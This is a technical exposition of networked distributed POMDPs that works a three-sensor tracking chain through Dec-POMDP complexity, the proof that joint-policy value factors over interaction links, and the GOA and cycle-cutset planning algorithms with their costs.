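# Networked distributed POMDPs: how local interaction helps optimal planning for teams with partial observations

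## Planning for a team whose members observe different things

A networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP) is a model of a cooperative team in which each member acts on its own observations and coordinates directly with only a few others. *Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) introduced the model with sensor networks in mind. A large field of sensors may have to follow several moving targets, but each sensor needs to cooperate only with those whose range overlaps its own. The model is a special case of the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which allows every member of a team to affect every other. Optimal plans for Dec-POMDPs take a great deal of computation to find, even for two agents and a handful of steps. ND-POMDPs are intended to reduce that computation by using the sparse pattern of interaction, but whether they do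 depends on what makes optimal planning so hard.

### The general model

The Dec-POMDP grew out of two models of a single decision-maker. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent sees the state of the world, picks an action, collects a reward that depends on both, and finds the world in a new state drawn from known probabilities. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state. It receives an observation that is only statistically related to the state, such as a noisy sensor reading, and has to act on the strength of everything it has observed so far. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, extended the POMDP to several agents that receive separate observations and work for one common reward. Their model has these parts:

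- a finite set of states S, and a known starting state or, in later versions, a probability distribution b over starting states;
- for each agent i, a finite set of actions Aᵢ (one action from each agent makes up a joint action a);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving from state s to state s′ under joint action a;
- for each agent i, a finite set of observations Ωᵢ, and probabilities O(o | a, s′) for each joint observation o;
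- a reward R(s, a), a single number for the whole team;
- a horizon T, the number of steps for which the team plans.

At every step, each agent picks an action, the joint action produces a reward and moves the world to a new state, and each agent receives only its own part of the joint observation. It does not see the reward or what the other agents did or observed. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, explain that a visible reward could leak information about the state, so a modeller who wants agents to know the reward must include it in their observations. Messages are also modelled as ordinary actions and observations. For example, if one agent can chalk a mark on a blackboard that another can see, making the mark is an action and seeing it is an observation.

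The goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the T steps. Usually, a central planner that has access to every probability in the model computes a plan for each agent before execution begins, and the agents then carry out their plans without further contact. The planner can therefore determine exactly what agent 2 would do after any sequence of observations, but it cannot make agent 1's action depend on something that only agent 2 will see.

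### Three sensors in a row

The smallest sensor network that Nair and colleagues used to test their algorithms illustrates the definition. Sensors 1, 2 and 3 form a chain. When present, target 1 is within range of sensors 1 and 2, and target 2 is within range of sensors 2 and 3. At each step, a sensor can scan west, scan east or turn off, and it then receives a reading of "target present" or "target absent". To track a target, two sensors must scan its location at the same time.

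| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when two sensors scan it together | +90 | +70 |
| Chance that it appears at the next step, if absent | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance that it is still there at the next step, if present | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Each sensor that scans unsuccessfully lowers the team's reward by 5, while a sensor that is off leaves it unchanged. A sensor misses a target that is there with probability 0.2 (a false negative) and reports one that is not there with probability 0.1 (a false positive). The sensors' actions don't affect where the targets go. Nair and colleagues call the part of the world that agents can't affect the unaffectable state. Here it is the whole state, and it has four values: both targets present, neither present, only the first present, or only the second present.

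The best choice for a single step is easy to calculate. If p is the probability that target 1 is in place, a joint scan by sensors 1 and 2 earns 90p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is better than turning off when p exceeds 1/10. For target 2, the threshold is 1/8. Coordination is difficult because sensor 2 can help sensor 1 or sensor 3 but not both, and neither neighbour observes which way it has turned.

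Noise makes this worse. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both scan target 1 while it is present. Their errors are independent, so with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 one of them reads "present" and the other "absent". If sensor 2's plan is to turn east after an "absent" reading, sensor 1 may go on scanning alone, for a reward of −5 and no chance of the 90.

### Why a belief about the world is not enough

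A single agent in a POMDP can handle noisy observations by summarizing its whole history as a belief (a probability for each state) and choosing its action from the belief alone. In a team, this belief is not enough, because an agent must also predict its teammates' actions to predict the next reward, and those actions depend on observations it has not seen.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows the effect in a one-step problem. Two rescuers are looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer sees only a private signal, which points to the victim's door 80 percent of the time, and then picks a door to enter. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and lose points if they split up. Someone who saw both signals and directed both rescuers would score 6.0 on average. If the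 penalty for splitting up is 2, the rescuers do best to follow their own signals, for an average of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do best to ignore them and both enter a door fixed in advance, for an average of 0. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, so a rescuer who sees a given signal has the same belief about the victim, but the best action differs because the penalty for splitting up differs.

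The value of one agent's plan depends on the plans of the others. Oliehoek and Amato add that, in general, no known summary of an agent's own history can replace the full history during execution without loss of quality. An optimal planner must therefore choose an action for every sequence of observations that an agent might receive.

### A plan as a tree of actions

A local policy maps each of one agent's possible observation histories, from the empty one at the start to those of length T − 1, to an action. It can be drawn as a tree. The root holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to a node that holds the next action. For a sensor with T = 2, one policy is "scan east; after 'present' scan east again; after 'absent' turn off", which has three nodes.

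The tree needs no branches for the agent's own past actions, because the policy and the observations determine them. Oliehoek and Amato note that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so a planner can search only deterministic trees.

Counting the trees is straightforward. With |Ω| possible observations, the tree has one node at the first step, |Ω| at the second, |Ω|² at the third, and so on, which makes

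m = 1 + |Ω| + |Ω|² + … + |Ω|^(T−1) = (|Ω|^T − 1) / (|Ω| − 1)

nodes in all. Each node can hold any of |A| actions, independently of the others, so an agent has |A|^m deterministic local policies. A joint policy is one local policy for each agent, and the counts for the separate agents multiply. For the sensors, with 3 actions and 2 observations:

| Horizon T | Nodes in the tree | Local policies of one sensor | Joint policies of three sensors |
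|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 19,683 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | about 10.5 billion |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

The number of joint policies grows faster with the horizon T than with the size of the team. At T = 3, a fourth sensor would multiply the number by 2,187. A fourth step would increase it far more, because a tree for T + 1 steps consists of a first action and a separate T-step tree for each observation. With three actions and two observations, each extra step therefore squares the number of local policies and then multiplies it by 3. This growth is doubly exponential in T, and it is faster with more observations. In a benchmark where two robots push boxes, with 4 actions and 5 observations each, Oliehoek and Amato count about 17 million joint policies at T = 2 and about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ at T = 4.

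Planning for a large team is hard even over a short horizon. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the example of twelve agents, each with two actions and two observations. Over two steps, each agent has only 8 policies, but the team has 8¹², or roughly 69 billion, joint policies. Their remedy is to count how many agents follow each policy, which works when the agents are interchangeable, but sensors at different points of a network generally are not.

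Evaluating a single joint policy takes work as well. Write h for a joint observation history and π(h) for the joint action that the policies select after it. The expected reward from state s onwards is then

V(s, h) = R(s, π(h)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(h)) · O(o | π(h), s′) · V(s′, ho),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and ho is the history h with o added at the end. At the last step only the first term remains. A computer fills in these values from the last step back to the first, and the average of V over the starting states is the value of the joint policy. For three sensors and T = 3 there are 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 joint histories, each to be combined with four states. The number of joint histories grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the horizon.

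### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Bernstein and colleagues gave strong grounds for doubting that any algorithm can always avoid most of the work that brute-force enumeration of joint policies requires. They showed that deciding whether any joint policy is worth at least K is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards, with a horizon smaller than the number of states.

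NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer could confirm a "yes" in exponential time if given the right solution. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Because Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem. Unlike many hardness results, this one does not rest on an unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues add that any exact algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is also how the number of policies grows. By comparison, the corresponding problem for an MDP can be solved in polynomial time, and exact algorithms for finite-horizon POMDPs take only exponential time.

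The proof by Bernstein and colleagues starts from a puzzle, which is to decide whether a large grid can be filled with given types of square tile, under rules about which types may lie side by side. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. They turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The game picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own position, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The difficulty is that neither agent knows the other's position, so the team can be sure of losing nothing only if both policies follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. Finding an optimal joint policy therefore also solves the puzzle.

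In this game, neither agent can influence which positions come up or what the other sees, so the problem is hard only because the agents share a reward but have different information. The ND-POMDP's rule that agents cannot affect each other's states or observations therefore cannot make every problem easy by itself. Accepting a slightly worse plan does not help in general either, because finding a joint policy within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-complete, according to a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that Oliehoek and Amato cite. But these results concern the worst case, and faster planning may still be possible on problems with some helpful structure.

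### Adding up local payoffs

The structure Nair and colleagues had in mind comes from distributed constraint optimization. A classical distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) involves neither chance nor time. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) describes it as a set of variables, each controlled by an agent and limited to a finite list of values, and a set of functions that each assign a cost or payoff to the values of a few variables. The task is to choose values for all the variables that maximize the total payoff or minimize the total cost. Suppose both targets are known to be in place and the three sensors act just once. The variables are the three actions. One payoff term links sensors 1 and 2 and is worth 90 if they scan target 1 together. Another links sensors 2 and 3 and is worth 70 if they scan target 2 together.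 Each sensor also has a small term for the cost of a wasted scan. Sensor 2 cannot scan both targets at once, so the maximum is 90, with sensor 3 switched off. No term contains both sensor 1 and sensor 3, so once sensor 2's action is fixed, the best action for each of the other two can be found separately.

DCOPs are also hard to solve (they are NP-hard), but researchers have developed many algorithms that exploit a sparse set of links. Fioretto and colleagues point out that the classical model does not account for uncertainty. Nair and colleagues proposed to account for it by letting each variable stand for a whole local policy instead of a single action. For the sensor chain at T = 3, each variable then has 2,187 possible values, one for each policy tree, and the payoff on the link between sensors 1 and 2 is the expected reward that their two policies earn together over all three steps.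 This works only if the value of a joint policy is a sum of such terms, which is not guaranteed even when the reward splits this way at every step. In a general Dec-POMDP, sensor 3's actions could change what sensor 2 observes, which could change sensor 2's later choices and therefore what sensors 1 and 2 earn together.

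## The proof that a team's value splits into a sum over small groups

An ND-POMDP excludes this kind of interference by assumption. Nair and colleagues define it as a Dec-POMDP in which the state, the probabilities and the reward split into parts that each belong to a single agent or a small group. From this they prove that the value of any joint policy is a sum over the same groups.

### The definition

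The state has n + 1 parts. Each agent i has a local state sᵢ, and the last part, sᵤ, is the unaffectable state. A sensor's local state could be the charge left in its battery, for example. The sensors in the three-sensor chain have no local state at all. The model then makes four assumptions:

- The transition probabilities are a product, P(s′ | s, a) = Pᵤ(s′ᵤ | sᵤ) · P₁(s′₁ | s₁, sᵤ, a₁) · … · Pₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, sᵤ, aₙ). This is transition independence.
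- The observation probabilities are a product, O(o | a, s′) = O₁(o₁ | a₁, s′₁, s′ᵤ) · … · Oₙ(oₙ | aₙ, s′ₙ, s′ᵤ). This is observation independence.
- The starting distribution is a product, b(s) = bᵤ(sᵤ) · b₁(s₁) · … · bₙ(sₙ).
- The reward is a sum, R(s, a) = Σₗ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, aₗ), where each l is a group of agents, and sₗ and aₗ are the local states and actions of its members.

Under transition independence, cold weather may drain every sensor's battery, because weather belongs to the unaffectable state, but one sensor's scan can't drain its neighbour's battery. Observation independence means that the sensors' errors are independent given the state, and that no agent's action alters another agent's reading. Varakantham, Marecki and colleagues (2007), in *Letting loose a SPIDER on a network of POMDPs*, give the example that what sensor 1 observes does not depend on what sensor 2 does. The sensors'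 readings can still be correlated. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 have both scanned the location of target 1, which is equally likely to be there or not. Each reads "present" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If the readings were unrelated, both would read "present" with probability 0.45², or about 0.20. The probability is actually 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325, because both sensors are looking at the same target.

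These are strong restrictions. Two robots that push the same box violate transition independence, because each one's action changes where the other's box ends up. Messages violate observation independence, because a message is an action by one agent that changes what another observes, so the members of an ND-POMDP team cannot communicate while they carry out their plans. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that the assumptions behind the model's efficient solutions also limit where it applies.

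### The interaction hypergraph

The groups in the reward define a graph whose nodes are the agents, with one link for each group l that has its own reward term Rₗ. Nair and colleagues call it the interaction hypergraph, because a link in a hypergraph may join any number of nodes. For example, a target that three sensors had to scan together would produce a link with three members. The neighbourhood of agent i, written Nᵢ, is the set of other agents that share at least one link with it.

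In the sensor chain, target 1 produces the link {1, 2} and target 2 the link {2, 3}. The term R₁₂ is 90 when sensor 1 scans east and sensor 2 scans west with target 1 in place, and R₂₃ is 70 for the matching scan of target 2. The penalty for scanning can be a separate term for one agent, as in Nair and colleagues' general description of their sensor problem, but such a term can always be absorbed into a larger link that contains the agent. Here R₁₂ can include the 5 that sensor 2 loses on an unsuccessful scan to the west, and R₂₃ the 5 that it loses on an unsuccessful scan to the east. Sensors 1 and 3 have only one link each, so their penalties go into that link. Two links are then enough, and the neighbourhoods are N₁ = {2}, N₂ = {1, 3} and N₃ = {2}.

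The graph records only which agents share a reward. Sensors 1 and 3 have no link, but the best policy for one can still depend on the other's situation. If the reward for target 2 were high enough, sensor 2 should always face east, which would leave sensor 1 without a partner, so sensor 1 should turn off.

### Splitting the value of a fixed joint policy

Fix a joint policy π, good or bad. For a link l, write hₗ for the observation histories of its members and πₗ for their policies. Let Vₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ) be the expected total, from the present step to the last, of the single reward term Rₗ. Nair and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that

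V(s, h) = Σₗ Vₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, hₗ).

If a Dec-POMDP's reward is a sum, its value is also a sum, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The proof must still show that the expected total for link l depends only on the unaffectable state and on the local states, histories and policies of the link's members.

The proof works backwards from the last step. At that step there is no future reward, so V(s, h) is just R(s, π(h)), the sum of the terms Rₗ. Each term depends only on sₗ, sᵤ and the members' actions, and each member's own history determines its action, so the claim holds at this step.

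Now assume that it holds one step later. To keep the formula short, write pᵤ for Pᵤ(s′ᵤ | sᵤ), and for each agent i write

pᵢ = Pᵢ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, sᵤ, πᵢ(hᵢ)) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | πᵢ(hᵢ), s′ᵢ, s′ᵤ),

the probability that agent i moves to s′ᵢ and then observes oᵢ. Transition and observation independence turn the recursion for V into

V(s, h) = Σₗ Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, πₗ(hₗ)) + Σ pᵤ · p₁ · … · pₙ · Σₗ Vₗ(s′ₗ, s′ᵤ, hₗoₗ),

where the middle sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o.

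Take a single link l and an agent j outside it. The future value Vₗ does not contain s′ⱼ or oⱼ, and neither does any other agent's factor. They occur only in pⱼ, so pⱼ can be summed over them separately. With s′ⱼ and s′ᵤ held fixed, the probabilities of agent j's possible observations add up to 1. The probabilities of its possible next local states then add up to 1 as well. Agent j drops out of the formula, and so does every other agent outside the link. What remains for link l is

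Rₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, πₗ(hₗ)) + Σ pᵤ · (the product of pᵢ over the members of l) · Vₗ(s′ₗ, s′ᵤ, hₗoₗ),

with a sum over s′ᵤ and the members' own next states and observations. This expression contains only the link's own quantities, and it is the expected total of Rₗ from the present step on. The claim therefore holds at this step too, and by repetition at every step back to the start.

In the chain, suppose sensor 3 scans west and target 2 is in place at the next step. Sensor 3 then reads "present" with probability 0.8 and "absent" with probability 0.2. The full formula for the link {1, 2} contains the same future value twice, weighted by 0.8 and by 0.2, and the two terms add up to the value itself.

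This step would fail if sensor 3's actions could blur sensor 2's readings. The probabilities of sensor 3's readings would still add up to 1, but its action would remain inside p₂, so the value of the link {1, 2} would depend on sensor 3's policy. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the range of rewards that one agent can affect grows with time when agents can influence their neighbours' states.

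The proof also relies on each agent acting only on its own history, a restriction that makes planning harder in most other respects. If a central controller chose sensor 2's action after seeing all three readings, that action would depend on what sensor 3 had observed, so the value of the link {1, 2} would depend on sensor 3 too.

The unaffectable state, by contrast, never drops out. In the chain, the value of the link {1, 2} can depend on target 2 even though R₁₂ does not, because after sensor 2 scans east, it may use its reading of target 2 to choose whether to turn back and help sensor 1.

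Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs*, give a second proof by induction. It concerns the occupancy state, the probability distribution over states and joint histories that a planner can compute from the policy followed so far. They show that the value of a joint policy depends on this distribution only through its marginals, meaning the probabilities of each link's own states and histories. They also point out that the result covers general Dec-POMDPs if a single link contains every agent. The sum then has only one term, so the split is useful only when the links are small.

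### Two steps on the sensor chain

The paper by Nair and colleagues gives the targets' movements and the rewards for the chain, but no starting distribution. Suppose each target is present at the start with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the team plans for two steps. A joint scan of target 1 at the first step is worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 10 = 40. At the second step, target 1 is present with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so a joint scan is worth 0.65 × 90 − 0.35 × 10 = 55. Two joint scans of target 1 are therefore worth 95.

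For target 2, the first joint scan is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 10 = 30. The probability that the target is present then rises to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575, so the second scan is worth 0.575 × 70 − 0.425 × 10 = 36. The total for the two scans is 66.

Sensor 2 must take part in all of these scans, and it can face only one way at a time. The table lists some of the team's options. Whenever sensor 2's schedule is fixed in advance, the neighbour it is not helping turns off.

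| What sensor 2 does | Value of link {1, 2} | Value of link {2, 3} | Value for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, then west | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| East, then east | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| West, then east | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| East, then west | 55 | 30 | 85 |
| West, then west after "present" or east after "absent" | 84.225 | 13.245 | 97.47 |

In the last row, sensor 2 uses what it observes. Sensor 1 scans east at both steps, while sensor 3 is off at the first step and scans west at the second. Each reading depends on the state after the action, so sensor 2's first reading is evidence about where target 1 is at the second step. That reading is "present" with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.555 and "absent" with probability 0.445. In this example, a lone scan counts as unsuccessful even if the target is there.

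At the second step, the reward on link {1, 2} is 90 if the target is there and sensor 2 reads it correctly (probability 0.52), −10 if sensor 2 reads "present" by mistake (0.035), and −5 if sensor 2 has turned away and sensor 1 scans alone (0.445). The average is 46.8 − 0.35 − 2.225 = 44.225, and adding the 40 from the first step gives 84.225. The reward on link {2, 3} averages 36 when sensor 2 turns east and is −5 when sensor 3 scans alone, so the link's value is 0.445 × 36 − 0.555 × 5 = 13.245.

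This last calculation illustrates the proposition. It requires the movements of target 1 and sensor 2's error rates, because they determine how often sensor 2 turns east, but nothing about sensor 1 (neither its policy nor its readings).

### Locality of interaction

Nair and colleagues define the local neighbourhood utility of agent i as the expected reward, from the start, on all the links that contain i. Kim, Nair and colleagues (2006), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Networked Distributed POMDPs*, write it out link by link:

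V[Nᵢ] = Σ over links l that contain i of Σ bᵤ(sᵤ) · bₗ(sₗ) · Vₗ(sₗ, sᵤ, no observations yet),

where bₗ is the product of the members' starting distributions and the inner sum runs over sₗ and sᵤ.

Proposition 2 is that two joint policies give agent i the same neighbourhood utility whenever they assign the same policies to i and its neighbours. This utility is the sum of the values of the links that contain i, so every other agent in those links is a neighbour of i. By Proposition 1, the value of a link depends only on its members' policies. An agent that is neither i nor a neighbour of i can therefore change its policy without changing the sum. Nair and colleagues call this property locality of interaction.

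The team's value is agent i's neighbourhood utility plus the value of all the links that do not contain i. Agent i's policy has no effect on the value of those links, so when the other agents' policies stay fixed, any gain in i's neighbourhood utility is an equal gain for the team. Sensor 1, for example, can find its best reply to sensor 2 without any information about sensor 3. Two agents that are not neighbours can also improve their policies at the same time without affecting each other's calculations.

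When a sensor changes its policy, a neighbour's neighbourhood utility can fall even if the team's value rises. Suppose sensor 2 always scans west, sensor 1 always scans east, and sensor 3 is off at first and then scans west with no benefit. The team's value is 95 − 5 = 90. In this chain, sensor 2's neighbourhood utility equals the team's value. If sensor 2 switches to the policy in the last row of the table, that value rises from 90 to 97.47, but sensor 1's neighbourhood utility falls from 95 to 84.225.

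*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) connects this property to the more general idea of a factored value function, which is a sum of components over subsets of agents and parts of the state. Any problem with such a value function has locality of interaction, and a planner can treat it as a constraint optimization problem. In the DCOP for the two-step chain, the variables stand for local policies, and the payoff on the link {1, 2} is a table with 27 × 27 = 729 entries, one for each pair of policies.

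### Why the search for the best policy does not split

Proposition 1 is about a joint policy that is already fixed. It would be a mistake to conclude that a planner can find the best policies for each link separately and then put them together. On the two-step chain, the best that sensors 1 and 2 can earn on their own link is 95, and the best that sensors 2 and 3 can earn on theirs is 66. The sum is 161, but no joint policy achieves it, because the figure of 95 requires sensor 2 to face west at both steps and the figure of 66 requires it to face east. In general,

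max over π of Σₗ Vₗ(πₗ) ≤ Σₗ max over πₗ of Vₗ(πₗ),

and the two sides can differ whenever links have an agent in common. Dibangoye and colleagues use the term "fully separable" for an objective whose groups share no agents. Such a problem falls apart into independent smaller ones. They call an objective "weakly separable" when it is a sum over groups that may overlap, and this weaker property is all that an ND-POMDP guarantees.

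Kim and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried to speed up the calculation of one agent's best reply to its neighbours. They could keep a separate running value for each of the agent's links, but they could not choose a separate action for each link, because an agent performs only one action at a time. The agent has to add up each action's values over all its links before picking the action with the highest total. For example, sensor 2 might be at the second step, after an "absent" reading of target 1, with both its neighbours scanning towards it. Target 1 would still be present with probability 0.13 / 0.445, or about 0.29.

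| Sensor 2's action | Link {1, 2} | Link {2, 3} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan west | 19.2 | −5 | 14.2 |
| Scan east | −5 | 36 | 31 |

Judged by the link {1, 2} alone, sensor 2 should scan west. The total favours east.

Best replies by single agents do not always lead to the best joint policy either. For example, the plan in which sensors 2 and 3 scan target 2 at both steps and sensor 1 stays off has a value of 66. Sensor 1 gains nothing by switching on because sensor 2 is facing the other way, and sensor 2 gains nothing by turning west because sensor 1 is off. Sensor 3 already has its best reply, so no agent can improve the plan on its own. A joint policy with a value of 97.47 exists, but at least two neighbours have to change their policies together to reach it.

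A planner that wants a guarantee of the best joint policy must therefore coordinate the choices across links, and the graph helps it to do so. On the chain, the problem can be rearranged as

max over π₂ of [ max over π₁ of V₁₂(π₁, π₂) + max over π₃ of V₂₃(π₂, π₃) ],

where V₁₂ and V₂₃ are now the values of the links from the start. Once sensor 2's policy is fixed, its two neighbours can look for their best replies independently, which is the idea that the global optimal algorithm (GOA) of Nair and colleagues extends to larger trees of agents. Going through sensor 2's 27 policies in this way shows that 97.47 is the most the team can earn in two steps.

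The rearrangement does not reduce the number of policies that sensor 2 has to go through, which still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Dibangoye and colleagues note that solving a finite-horizon ND-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete in the worst case, as it is for general Dec-POMDPs.

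## Counting the work: why the saving is largest when agents interact in pairs

GOA applies this rearrangement at every agent in a tree of any size. The work saved depends on the shape of the interaction graph and the size of the groups that share a reward. The published version handles only binary interactions, which are reward terms that involve exactly two agents.

### Up the tree and back down

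Suppose first that the links form a tree, so that exactly one path joins any two agents. Any agent can serve as the root. Each of the others then has one parent, which is its neighbour on the path to the root, and its remaining neighbours are its children. GOA takes these steps:

1. The root lists all of its local policies and passes them to its children one at a time.
2. For each policy it receives, a child goes through all of its own policies. It computes what each one earns on the link with the parent, and adds the best values that its own children can return for that policy.
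3. The child returns the highest total to its parent and records which of its policies achieved it.
4. Each agent stores the sum of its children's values for each of its own policies, so it has to ask for them only once.
5. When the root has gone through all of its policies, it keeps the one with the highest total and passes it down. Each child looks up its recorded reply and passes that on in turn.

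In symbols, let Vᵢⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ) be the value of the link between agent i and its parent j over the whole horizon. The value that agent i returns is

Wᵢ(πⱼ) = max over πᵢ of [ Vᵢⱼ(πᵢ, πⱼ) + Σ Wₖ(πᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over the children k of agent i. A leaf has no children, so it simply returns the most that it can earn with its parent when the parent follows πⱼ. Higher up, Wᵢ(πⱼ) also includes the most that the agents below i can earn. Agents in different branches share no reward term, so they can reply to πᵢ separately. Repeating this argument up to the root shows that the root's highest total is the value of an optimal joint policy. Varakantham and colleagues trace the two passes to DPOP, a DCOP algorithm that sends values up a tree and choices back down.

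On the two-step sensor chain, sensor 1 can be the root, with sensor 2 as its child and sensor 3 as sensor 2's child. For each of its 27 policies, sensor 2 needs the value of sensor 3's best reply, which it adds to the reward it earns with sensor 1. The table gives sensor 2's best reply to three of sensor 1's policies.

| Sensor 1's policy | Sensor 2's best reply | Link {1, 2} | Link {2, 3} | Value returned to sensor 1 |
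|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, then off | East, then east | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| East, then off | West, then east | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| East, then east | West, then west after "present" or east after "absent" | 84.225 | 13.245 | 97.47 |

The last row has the optimal value, 97.47, so sensor 1 keeps "scan east at both steps". Sensor 2 then looks up its reply to that policy, and sensor 3 looks up its reply to sensor 2's policy.

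Sensor 3's best reply depends on sensor 2's policy but not on sensor 1's, so sensor 2 can reuse the same 27 stored sums for each policy of sensor 1. Without them, sensor 3 would repeat its search for each of sensor 1's policies, and the link {2, 3} would take 27³ = 19,683 evaluations instead of 27² = 729. In a chain of n agents with the root at one end, the last link would then take 27ⁿ evaluations, as many as there are joint policies. Choosing the middle sensor as the root avoids the repetition in a chain of three, because both its neighbours are leaves, but longer chains need the stored sums wherever the root is.

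### The cost on a tree

Nair and colleagues give no formula for the cost of GOA, but one follows from these steps. Write P for the number of local policies of one agent, and suppose that all n agents have equally many. A tree of n agents has n − 1 links. On each link, GOA evaluates every policy of the child with every policy of the parent exactly once, so the total is

(n − 1)P² link evaluations.

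Brute force examines every joint policy, and there are Pⁿ of them. For the chain of three sensors, the numbers are:

| Horizon T | Local policies of one sensor (P) | Link evaluations in GOA (2P²) | Joint policies (P³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 1,458 | 19,683 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 9,565,938 | 10,460,353,203 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 4 × 10¹⁴ | about 3 × 10²¹ |

At T = 3, GOA does about 1,100 times fewer evaluations than brute force. Each evaluation also takes less computation because it covers only two sensors, which have 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 joint observation histories over three steps. Three sensors have 73, and ten have more than a million. However, a brute-force planner could also get this second advantage by computing the link values in advance and adding them up for each joint policy. The tree itself reduces the search from Pⁿ to (n − 1)P² evaluations.

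This difference grows quickly with team size. At T = 3, each extra sensor in the chain multiplies the number of joint policies by 2,187 but adds only 4.8 million link evaluations to GOA. A chain of ten sensors has about 2.5 × 10³³ joint policies, and GOA finds the best of them with 43 million link evaluations.

The work still grows steeply with the horizon. At a million evaluations per second, GOA would need about ten seconds for the three-sensor chain at T = 3 and about 13 years at T = 4, where P² for a single link is about 2 × 10¹⁴. For three sensors, GOA at T = 4 needs some 39,000 times as many evaluations as brute force at T = 3, so the tree structure saves less work than the extra step adds. For a chain of five or more sensors, it saves more than the extra step adds, because the number of joint policies at T = 3 exceeds the number of link evaluations at T = 4.

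Locality therefore lowers the exponent on P from n, the number of agents, to 2, but P itself still grows doubly exponentially. Oliehoek and Amato likewise observe that algorithms for ND-POMDPs usually scale much better with the number of agents than general algorithms do.

These counts apply when GOA evaluates every pair of policies on every link. Varakantham and colleagues later used upper bounds to skip many of these evaluations.

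### Cutting the cycles

Many networks are not trees. Suppose the three sensors stand in a triangle, with a target between each pair. Each sensor still has two directions to scan, so P does not change. But sensors 1 and 3 now share a reward term, so they can no longer reply to sensor 2 separately.

Nair and colleagues extend GOA to graphs with cycles by using a cycle-cutset, a set of agents whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. The planner tries every joint policy of the cutset agents, runs GOA on the remaining agents for each one, and keeps the best result overall. While a cutset agent's policy is fixed, the value of its link to another agent depends only on the other agent's policy. The link therefore acts as a reward term for that one agent and does not create a cycle.

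If the cutset has c agents, the planner runs GOA Pᶜ times, and each run takes at most (n − c − 1)P² evaluations of the remaining links. The total is therefore at most

(n − c − 1)P^(c+2).

*An Evaluation of Structural Parameters for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives a bound with the same exponent, n·exp(c + 2), for calculating probabilities in a network of random variables by fixing the variables in a cutset.

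For a ring of ten sensors, the cutset needs only one agent. Removing it leaves a chain of nine agents with eight links, so the total is 8P³, or about 8.4 × 10¹⁰ at T = 3. That is roughly 2,000 times the total for a chain of ten, which has only one fewer link, but still far below 2.5 × 10³³.

Closing the chain into a triangle removes the whole saving in the number of combinations. The cutset again contains one agent, and a single link joins the other two, so the planner examines P × P² = P³ combinations, which is every joint policy of the team. It can still save some effort by calculating the values of the three links in advance, which takes 3P² evaluations, or about 14 million at T = 3. But it then has to add three of these values for each of the 10.5 billion joint policies.

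### Eliminating agents one at a time

A planner can also handle cycles without fixing any agent's policy. Oliehoek and Amato describe GOA as essentially a form of non-serial dynamic programming, also known as variable elimination. To eliminate an agent, the planner finds that agent's best reply to every combination of policies its remaining neighbours could follow. It records the resulting values in a table, which replaces the agent and all its links. The table depends on the policies of all those neighbours, so it joins them into one group.

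When the planner eliminates a leaf of a tree, the leaf's only remaining neighbour is its parent, so the table has P entries. These are the values Wᵢ(πⱼ) that the leaf returns in GOA. *Accelerating Exact and Approximate Inference for (Distributed) Discrete Optimization with GPUs* (2016) likewise states that the values an agent sends up the tree in DPOP are equivalent to the function produced by eliminating that agent.

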